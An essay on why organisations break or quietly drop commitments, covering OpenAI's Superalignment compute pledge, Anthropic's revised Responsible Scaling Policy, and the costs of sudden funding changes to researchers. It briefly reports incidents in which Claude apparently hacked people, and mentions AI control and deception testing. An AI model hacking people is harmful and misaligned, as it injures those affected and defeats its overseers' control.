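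It is also hard to tell from an organisation's past behaviour whether it has committed itself. From 1996 to 2007, the interest rates that outsiders expected a year ahead were very close to those a simple rule prescribed, so the committee had apparently made its usual behaviour clear. Campbell and colleagues noted that the committee need not have committed itself to the rule, but that expectations would have looked the same if it had. Outsiders can tell the difference only when following the rule becomes unpleasant for the committee.

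A central bank has only its reputation to hold it to its promises, and the same is true of most laboratories that make safety pledges. Reputation can be enough to make such promises work. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) found that "Odyssean" statements by the US Federal Reserve's policy committee, which commit it to a future course of action, appeared to help the economy from about the end of 2011. In the years just after the crisis, though, following a fixed rule would have worked better than the guidance the committee gave.

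### Why a sensible promise becomes tempting to break

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why reputation matters so much. If it would be best for nobody to build houses on a flood plain, a government could announce that it will never build dams there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Patents pose a similar problem. Once somebody has invented a useful product, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but people who expected to lose their patents would have less reason to invent.

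Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best plan today but includes an action that will no longer look best when the time comes to take it. For example, a laboratory might promise a large amount of computing power to recruit a team of safety researchers.

- With the promised computers, the team's work is worth 12 to the laboratory. The same computers would earn 8 in product development, so keeping the promise leaves the laboratory 4 better off than having no team.
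- Once the team has arrived, its work is worth 5 even without the extra computers. Breaking the promise therefore leaves the laboratory 5 better off than having no team.
- If the researchers foresee this, they do not come, and the laboratory gains nothing.

A laboratory that could bind itself to its promise would gain 4. Reputation may have the same effect. If the laboratory hopes to recruit another team next year and would gain 4 from doing so, it keeps its promise, because breaking it would bring in 1 more now but lose 4 later. But if one of its products becomes popular, the computers might be worth 13 in product development this year. Keeping the promise would then leave the laboratory 1 worse off than having no team, while breaking it would still leave it 5 better off. The laboratory would therefore gain 6 by breaking the promise, which is more than the 4 its reputation is worth.

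Everyone in this example could have been honest. Kydland and Prescott also stressed that short-sightedness is not the cause. Even a planner who considers the whole future has no reason to count the benefits that an earlier promise has already produced.

An organisation can reduce the temptation by writing exceptions into the promise. Charles Evans, one of Campbell's co-authors, proposed that the American committee keep rates at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The first AI safety policies similarly committed a company to take a stated precaution if a model could do something dangerous.

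An organisation may break a promise because it is tempted to, or because it has learned something that shows the promise was a mistake. Outsiders would usually want to forgive the second more readily, but a company under pressure has good reason to claim it learned something when it actually gave in to temptation.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team's goal was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI pledged to give this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

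OpenAI's promise was unusually specific, but smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, although the Center for AI Safety's newsletter told readers that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, so that it owed the team 20 units over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year, it would use 4,000 units over the period, and the pledge would amount to 0.5% of the total. The announcement also gave no schedule, so outsiders could not check at the end of a year whether OpenAI was on course.

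Sutskever and Leike left in the middle of May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build advanced AI that was safe. But Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind", that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same week, ten months after announcing it, and described this as integrating its members more deeply into the company's other research.

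A few days later, Fortune reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike had written under his own name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that he was right and the company had "a lot more to do". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then issued a longer statement that discussed testing, security and preparing for more capable systems but did not address the 20%.

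OpenAI could argue that it has not yet broken the pledge, since the four years run until July 2027 and other teams also do alignment research. It does not appear to have published figures that would settle the question. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI had changed its priorities without saying so long before it closed the team. Anyone who had joined because of the pledge would have found out while working there, and people outside learned of it from a resignation and Fortune's report.

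In October 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had set up in September 2024, and made the team's leader its chief futurist. OpenAI moved people from both teams to other jobs, so some of the work may have continued. But each closure made it harder for outsiders to tell who was responsible for what the company had promised in 2023.

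OpenAI has since given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's fund for independent research. When it announced the grant, OpenAI said that laboratories like itself are especially well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. That is fair, and it is also why the 20% mattered. A grant to outsiders does not show how much computing power OpenAI gives its own alignment researchers.

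### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

Anthropic's pledge was more detailed than OpenAI's, and the company withdrew it far more openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out a series of AI Safety Levels. When a model's abilities passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic was to introduce stricter safeguards. If Anthropic could not do so in time, it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

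The second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund judged it the most significant update to the policy so far. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops the promise to stop alone and instead requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared", though it has promised to grade its progress and keeps a public log of changes to them.

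Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing them did not show that the danger was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The second was political. Anthropic had hoped its warnings would help persuade governments to act, but the American government had become more interested in competition and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that considered the highest level of protection against theft by governments "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral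 commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The company could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Only part of this was new information. Anthropic learned from experience how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. But by its own account, it had recognised from the start that it might not be able to meet the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. The order of events also fits Kydland and Prescott's argument. By 2026 Anthropic had already had much of the benefit of its promise: OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, lawmakers had borrowed the idea, and the company's own staff had built better safeguards. The most burdensome requirements were still to come. Anthropic had kept its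 word in May 2025 by introducing the third level of safeguards, but the burden was manageable, so outsiders could not yet tell whether it would keep its promise when doing so became harder.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest case against Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He gave the company credit for admitting the change early instead of rewriting the policy just before releasing a dangerous model. But he thought it had broken promises people had relied on. He wrote that from then on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and he expected laboratories and governments to find it harder to trust one another.

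Part of his evidence was what Anthropic's staff had told people. When a critic complained that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Ruben Bloom, who also works there, saw a pattern in employees' reassurances. In 2022 they had told him that Anthropic would not push forward the abilities of the most advanced AI, and after it did, they pointed to the policy.

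Anthropic's defenders answered that the policy had always allowed for revision. Hubinger said he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments and pushed for the new version, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. But he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of those promises.

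It is reasonable to ask for evidence of harm to people who relied on the promise, because such harm is the main difference between a broken promise and a revised plan. This evidence is hard to provide. People who took a job in 2024 partly because of the policy have seldom written that down, and private conversations leave no record. The text permitted changes, but the company's behaviour is harder to judge. A company that lets its employees describe a revisable policy as binding gets the goodwill that comes with a commitment when it has only stated an intention.

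People could also agree that Anthropic should drop the promise and still blame the company for having made it. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, but that Anthropic should be accountable for having published it. If observers forgave every promise that its maker later found unwise, they could not rely on promises to predict what an organisation would do.

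Part of the replacement has been useful. Anthropic gave METR, the model evaluator, access to unpublished material to examine part of the first Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic would not have arranged such a review if it only wanted praise. But METR's verdict did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, whereas a missed requirement under the old policy was supposed to.

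Mowshowitz complained in a follow-up post that Anthropic now had "public goals" that were not commitments, and that its commitments were not real commitments either. The policy has also kept changing, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3 took effect. Frequent revision does not harm a forecast and may improve it, but it makes any one version a poor basis for a three-year plan.

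### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The argument about Anthropic's reliability resumed in October 2026, after someone leaked a draft bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden parts of state law on AI safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had supported overriding state law only in exchange for a very strong national standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) did not think the draft set such a standard. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had agreed to revise the draft.

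Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, used the occasion to ask what kind of company Anthropic was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) set out the nine items he listed. Four concerned the speed of Anthropic's work: a team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude now leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concerned safety policy: version 3, and a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses internally. The others were the draft bill, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked people. The letter attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than the model's goals, a claim Anthropic later retracted.

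Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin directly and at length. He said the first four items were ordinary business that predated his recent call for the industry to slow down. He defended the two policy changes, saying the company needed flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility for them.

Amodei then gave his own list of actions that had helped safety and lost Anthropic money or political goodwill. The company had supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had also installed strict filters against biological misuse, quarrelled with the Department of War, and argued for controls on chip exports. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) picks out two other examples: the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under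 Chinese control.

The two lists are evidence about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's acts are costly signals, and they suggest that Anthropic cares about safety more than a company interested only in profit would. Some are stronger evidence than others. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial but thought that other considerations had left Anthropic no choice in several cases, and a company with no choice reveals little about its values. Most of Calvin's items are cases in which Anthropic surprised people who had listened to it. A company can make real sacrifices for safety while its statements remain a poor guide to what it will do. Somebody deciding whether to work at Anthropic may care most about the sacrifices, but a rival deciding whether to slow down because Anthropic has promised to do so needs to know whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

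Five weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy no longer required it to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks may not be long enough to count. But the pause is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance, though it came too late for anyone who needed to know in February whether Anthropic would do this.

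### 80,000 Hours admits a preference

An organisation can also disappoint people without having promised them anything. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to compare ways of helping others and choose the best. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of very capable AI go well. Its existing advice on other problems stayed online.

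80,000 Hours had ranked AI among the most important problems for years, so the change was smaller than the announcement may have suggested to a newcomer. Supporters argued that the change was more honest, because groups in the movement had long counted people moving into AI work as one of their main successes, and it was better for readers to know this before taking advice.

Critics replied that being open about giving less attention to comparing problems was no substitute for helping people compare them. Many people had come to 80,000 Hours for that help, and some of them might do more good working on animal welfare or global health. If the advisers had wanted each person to find their own best option, the critics argued, then helping with the comparison was the service they were there to provide. The critics also worried that an organisation that treats the comparison as finished will be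 slow to notice if its answer is wrong.

Whether such openness earns trust probably depends on what the reader already knew. Readers who had noticed the preference for AI learn only that 80,000 Hours is willing to state it, which is reassuring. Those who had thought the advice was neutral also learn that earlier advice may have been less neutral than it seemed, and they may well trust the organisation less than if it had kept quiet. This gives organisations a reason to stay silent about a tendency that most of their audience has not noticed, and the reason becomes stronger the longer they wait.

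### How much trust an explanation saves

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an observer might weigh a dropped pledge. Call an organisation reliable if it keeps its word unless it has a good reason not to, and then usually tells the people who were counting on it. The observer thinks an organisation is 80% likely to be reliable, and expects the following:

- A reliable organisation drops a pledge and explains why 18% of the time. It drops one silently 2% of the time, and otherwise keeps it.
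- An unreliable organisation drops a pledge with an explanation 20% of the time and silently 60% of the time.

If the organisation explains, the chance that it is reliable is

(0.80 × 0.18) ÷ (0.80 × 0.18 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.144 ÷ 0.184 ≈ 78%

If it drops the pledge silently and the observer finds out, the chance is

(0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.016 ÷ 0.136 ≈ 12%

An observer who hears only that the organisation has dropped the pledge, but not how, should put the chance at 50%. If the organisation keeps its pledge, the chance rises to 94%. In this example, an explanation protects most of the existing trust in the organisation but does not add any, and keeping the pledge would have been much better for its reputation.

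When an organisation explains a change, people's trust in it also stays roughly where it was. Someone who thought the organisation was 10% likely to be reliable would lower that estimate to 9%. This may be one reason Anthropic's announcement settled so little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the slightest confidence in the policy.

The figure of 78% depends on unreliable organisations seldom explaining themselves. If they see that explanations work, they can start writing them, since any company with a communications department can produce a good post about hard lessons and a changing environment. The table keeps the reliable organisations' behaviour the same and changes only how the unreliable ones drop their pledges.

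| Unreliable organisations explain | Unreliable organisations stay silent | Trust after an explained change | Trust after a silent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 78% | 12% |
| 50% | 30% | 59% | 21% |
| 72% | 8% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, both kinds of organisation explain nine dropped pledges out of ten, so an explanation does not help to tell them apart. Repeated changes also become much more damaging. In the first row, an organisation that explains a second dropped pledge falls only from 78% to 76%. In the second row it falls from 59% to 34%. Bloom's complaint about two successive reassurances from Anthropic makes more sense if he thought that a company that did not intend to keep its word would also have explained itself.

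Imitation harms the reliable organisations most. Their explanations are as honest as before, but readers believe them less because of what others have written. If explaining takes effort and exposes them to criticism, some may decide to stop. An explanation can keep its value only if it includes something that less reliable organisations would find hard to imitate, such as figures that outsiders can check or access for a reviewer who is free to publish an unwelcome verdict.

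## What does a sudden or unannounced change cost?

When priorities change, researchers have to learn a new subject, find new collaborators and abandon half-finished work, even if everyone hears of the change a year ahead. An announcement cannot remove this disruption, only reduce the extra harm when people hear of the change too late to prepare, or not at all. Critics of an abrupt change can easily blame its abruptness for both the disruption and the extra harm. The best measurements of each come from outside AI safety, mostly from biomedicine.

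### The cost of changing subject

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work and how well the new work did. They used about 26 million scientific papers and more than a million US patents. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal and compared the result with the same researcher's earlier citations:

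distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists of counts. The distance is 0 if the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the lists have no journal in common. A researcher who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has moved 0.5.

Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of the papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest. This decline with distance appeared in nearly every field and had grown steeper over five decades.

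Such a comparison cannot show that moving caused the decline, because researchers may change subject when they have run out of good ideas and would have done badly wherever they went. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events outside researchers' control. Scientists who had relied on someone else's paper that was later retracted tended to move further from their old work, and their new papers had less impact. The Covid-19 pandemic drew many scientists into a new subject, and those whose earlier work was further from it did worse. These results make it more plausible that moving caused the decline, but do not settle it, since a retraction can also damage the reputation of everyone who worked on related topics.

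An outside reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the benefits of changing subject needed more attention (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences, and questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field.

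By this measure, an interpretability researcher who stops improving sparse autoencoders and starts building linear probes would probably move only a short distance, because they still use the same models, much of the same code and the same literature. A mathematician at MIRI who took up policy work in 2024 would have moved much further. The figures of 7.4% and 2.2% are therefore a poor guide to what Google DeepMind's team lost, but they may be more relevant to theorists who are asked to become policy advisers.

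Some of the harm from a sudden change falls on people who have not yet begun their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were at a disadvantage if they came from another discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A letter of recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline removed roughly three quarters of the disadvantage at admission, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive. If the same is true in AI safety, a student who knows somebody working on the new agenda can follow a laboratory's change of direction far more easily than one who doesn't.

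### What it takes to make scientists move

Funders often assume that researchers will change topics to get funding. Myers (2020) tested this in *The Elasticity of Science* at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also holds competitions on narrow subjects such as childhood brain tumours, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each competition.

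Myers compared scientists' published work with what each competition asked for, then looked at who applied. Money had some effect, but similarity to past work had far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity affected a scientist's decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

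In the paper's appendix, Myers gives an example of how hard even a small change of topic can be for a scientist. A virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An easy next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same animals. A project at the average distance from that work would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV. Myers estimated that the difference between these two projects, which look almost alike to most outsiders, mattered as much to the scientist as a fourfold increase in expected grant money.

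In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's research costs roughly $4 million, more than the NIH gives under any of its common grants. He also compared applicants with equally good proposals who won or lost a funding competition because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more and moved towards the competition's subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. Laboratory equipment explains some of the resistance to change, since a single item can cost more than $100,000. Myers suggests that specialised knowledge and personal taste explain more of it.

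AI safety researchers seldom need new laboratory equipment, and the distance between agendas is often small, so $4 million is surely too high a figure for most of them. Myers also found that the extra cost of these competitions may be more than offset because they attract more productive scientists. The finding most useful for AI safety is that researchers do not readily change direction even when someone pays them to. Myers knew of no grant whose sole purpose was to let a laboratory change its focus, so researchers who have to move mostly absorb the lost output and time themselves. Those who hear early can spread that loss over months when they are still paid for their old work.

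### When the money stops without warning

To isolate the effect of suddenness, a study needs people whose work and funding stay the same except for an unexpected break. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines such breaks in the NIH's main research grant, the R01. It lasts four or five years, after which the laboratory can apply to renew it. The study includes only grants that the NIH renewed. For about a fifth of them, the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old money ended, sometimes because Congress had passed the budget late.

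They linked the grants to university payrolls, tax records and the census, and compared people in laboratories with and without a funding gap. In laboratories with only one R01, a gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of these people appear to have left the country, and nearly nine in ten published less than before. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose grants had no gap.

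The losses fell on the people with the least protection. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers were 6.1 points more likely to be without an American job, while professors, who had long contracts, kept theirs. In laboratories with several R01s, a funding gap had no measurable effect. A companion study, *Science, Interrupted*, helps explain why. Laboratories with a gap cut their spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying fewer people, and other grants lessened the effect.

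The NIH is unlikely to have simply delayed money to weaker laboratories. Among laboratories with one R01, those with a funding gap had published more beforehand, about 12 papers a year compared with nine for those without a gap. The estimates also held up when the researchers adjusted for how many times a laboratory had to resubmit its application, a rough measure of what reviewers thought of it.

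Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities cannot cover even a brief interruption. The result also fits what six laboratory heads told them about the constant worry of not knowing whether or when money would come. One recalled a technician who looked for other work because of the uncertainty and had left by the time the grant came through. People have to decide whether to leave before they know how long a gap will last, so a short gap can be just as likely to drive them away as a long one.

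The same interviews show that warnings can also do harm. One university's union contract required laboratory heads to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not yet secure. Some people who are warned will leave, even if the money then arrives on time. A research organisation that tells its staff about every change it is considering could lose people over changes it never makes.

A late grant is less disruptive than a change of priorities, because these laboratories got their money and continued the same research. If a temporary funding gap of a month or two can end a scientific career, a permanent withdrawal without notice should do at least as much damage. The comparison works best for small charities that depend on one funder, as many in AI safety do. A team inside a large AI company is more like a laboratory with several grants, since the company can move its people to other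 work.

Sudden increases are wasteful too. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, examines the doubling of the NIH's budget over five years. It argues that a gradual increase costs less, because people and laboratories need time to expand, and causes less disruption when growth slows. The number of American biomedical papers kept rising after 1999, but no faster than before. As the essay acknowledges, nobody can be sure a slower increase would have produced more. AI safety may soon see a similar increase, as its main funder expects to more than double its giving in 2026.

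The NIH has since contracted abruptly too. Its own workforce fell from around 21,100 in the 2024 fiscal year to about 17,100, after dismissals, pressure to leave and a months-long hiring freeze. KFF Health News spoke to half a dozen scientists who had quit years earlier than planned because of the upheaval of 2025. Six interviews are too few to estimate how many left for that reason, but they suggest that sudden cuts also drive out people nobody meant to dismiss.

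### The Future Fund collapses

AI safety and neighbouring fields have also lost funders suddenly. The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 to support ambitious projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion. When FTX failed in November, the fund had made grants worth around $100 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry.

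The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and explained why in an open letter. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted the team's admission that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The team could no longer process payments and had fundamental doubts about whether the business financing the fund was honest.

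This was a collapse rather than a change of priorities, since nobody had decided that the work mattered less. But it is an unusually clear example of the harm a sudden change can do even when it is announced promptly. The team told everyone almost at once, but grantees needed time to adjust and had none. The news came too late for anyone who had already resigned from a job or hired an assistant because they had been promised a grant. The letter was still valuable, because anyone who read it that evening could stop spending in expectation of money that would never come.

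How long such a grantee needs to find new funding depends on how quickly another funder can decide. At one large institute of the NIH, a successful application typically takes between 8 and 20 months to lead to funding. Private funders are usually faster. Suppose a small organisation needs five months to find a new funder and has savings for two. If its grant stops without warning, it cannot pay anyone for three months. Three months' notice would prevent that gap, and the organisation would lose only the time it spends on applications. The harm depends on the difference between the notice and the time needed to find other money, so an announcement that only inconveniences one group can force another to close.

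FTX's collapse also left the surviving groups more dependent on one source of funding. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook who gives away most of his fortune with his wife, Cari Tuna, later wrote that while FTX was giving, it had felt as though the field was gaining a variety of funders. After it collapsed, he became "quite fixated" on the lack of variety again.

### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

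Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, has for years been the main source of money for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which finds and recommends the grants. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It had already told the grantees who were immediately affected, apologised to them and insisted that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. Good Ventures had expanded so quickly that its leaders no longer had time to engage properly with everything it funded.

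Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, published the news on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), he apologised for the "negative surprise" and for not having anticipated it better. He also warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes, which includes AI safety.

Good Ventures therefore gave more notice than the Future Fund could, and it disclosed the change, its rough size and one of its reasons. But neither announcement listed the areas Good Ventures was leaving. A reader asked for a list, pointing out that other funders, small donors and people planning new organisations needed to know where money would be short. Another reader supplied a partial list from private knowledge: wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, gene editing, and digital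 minds (research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern). Of these, Berger had mentioned only digital minds, as an area Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore.

Good Ventures had said it hoped other donors would take over some of the work. Without a list of what needed support, donors who wanted to help had to find out through acquaintances. Moskovitz explained in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* that sharing details of particular decisions gave critics more to attack. He wrote that people in the movement responded to every explanation by demanding more, so "I'll choose to be less legible instead." His answer was candid, and reasonable for a donor who was spending hours replying to strangers, but it shifted the burden from Good Ventures to people who had to guess which work needed support.

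The guessing soon became a dispute. An organisation that keeps its reasons private can't easily correct other people's accounts of them. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong argued that Good Ventures was excluding particular communities and conclusions rather than reducing the number of subjects it funded. Moskovitz agreed in part, writing that he had needed "broad strokes" because he could not know every grantee and felt responsible for what they did. In a later forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, people argued over whether Open Philanthropy avoided anyone to the right of the political centre. One person replied only, "This is false." Others searched the public grants database for counterexamples and found a few, including support for an arm of the American Conservative Union in 2021.

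Grantees' reports show why a withdrawal of less than 5% could still be serious. According to the same thread, funding from the areas that Good Ventures left had supported much of the previous 18 months' work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, including its publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund promised to keep the insect research going through 2026. Other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding, and work on digital minds had some funding but no long-term commitments. The writer worried most about the outlook beyond the next year or two. These accounts come from people who wanted more donations, and the writer called part of the estimate speculative, but nobody disputed that Good Ventures had withdrawn the money.

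Habryka's complaint concerned an earlier decision. He had been building Lightspeed Grants, a service meant to help new donors give to important causes, and had asked Open Philanthropy to fund its development. After about six months of delays, he wrote, the funder's staff told him "out of the blue" that they would fund nothing of his except LessWrong, when he still expected to explain his plans. He largely stopped working on the service as a result. It might have brought in some of the other donors everyone wanted a year later. Moskovitz replied that the field had lost valuable time and accepted much of the responsibility.

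Funders can soften a withdrawal with an exit grant, a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other money or close in an orderly way. Open Philanthropy uses exit grants, and its public grants list includes one of $69,900 to Crate Free USA, a farm animal charity, though nothing connects that grant with the 2024 withdrawal. Neither Good Ventures nor Berger mentioned exit grants or a notice period when they announced that change, so other grantees could not tell what to expect if they lost their funding too.

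In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its decision and was again willing to consider digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. Berger's colleagues did not consider this a big change, because they were by then working with more donors. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* had described working with other funders as a major change of direction with early success. But the reversal took sixteen months, which is a long time for a researcher to go without a salary. Tham and colleagues found that most people who left after a short gap in funding had not returned five years later, so restoring a budget may not bring them back.

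### Who hears of a silent change

An unannounced change is rarely a secret, because staff know about it and so do their friends. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew they were short of computing power long before newspapers reported it.

An exchange from 2024 shows how people can learn of such changes. Someone who had last spent much time in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2023 was about to spend a few weeks at Constellation, a Berkeley office that many AI safety researchers share. The visitor was going partly to absorb "through osmosis" how technical work had changed. Asking on the office's chat channel seemed quicker, so the visitor did that and published the answers with the contributors' permission.

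The replies described which areas people were moving into. Control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers, was "on the rise". Tests for dangerous capabilities had become a major focus for laboratories and governments. One person guessed that the number of people in the office who considered information security a priority had perhaps doubled since the year before.

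Two of the answers described things that had not gone well. Neel Nanda wrote that many of the best interpretability teams were concentrating on SAEs. He found SAEs very promising, but noted that they had yet to beat simpler methods "in a fair fight on a real world task". His team's announcement the following March reported the result of such a test. A reader of the channel in 2024 therefore knew which test an insider was waiting for, and could have delayed starting a thesis on SAEs until someone had run it.

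Another contributor had heard rumours of failed experiments in scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. The experiments "never saw the light of day", which the contributor said made it harder to judge the papers that had come out on the subject. Without the data or methods, insiders who heard such rumours could not find out what had gone wrong, but they at least knew that the published record was too positive. A doctoral student in another country who read only the papers had no reason to suspect this.

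Outsiders saw any of this only by luck, because the visitor thought to ask for permission. Most conversations of this kind stay private. Transformer reported in December 2025 that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners at the same office or at a leading AI company. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, one of the three common answers was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

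People who rely on private conversation have good reasons. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said he could message somebody he knew but had to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in his field were like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described people who expect very powerful AI within two years and feel they cannot stand around writing. Private conversation is faster than publication and often franker, so requiring everything to be put in public documents could easily leave even insiders knowing less.

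An unannounced change harms researchers outside the laboratory, who keep choosing projects based on its old priorities. Suppose that two outside researchers a month begin a year-long project on an agenda the laboratory has quietly left, and that a third of them would have chosen differently if they had known. After a year, eight people have started projects they would not have picked. If the laboratory moved six of its own people, its silence has misdirected more researchers than it moved. The eight projects may still be worth something, and some may even rescue an agenda that was left with too few people, though none of the eight researchers chose their project for that reason.

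An unannounced change also worsens an existing inequality. The study of doctoral admissions suggests that a contact in the new field removes most of the disadvantage of moving there. If so, the people who hear of a change first can also act on it most easily, while outsiders hear late and find it harder to move.

### What yearly reviews can repair

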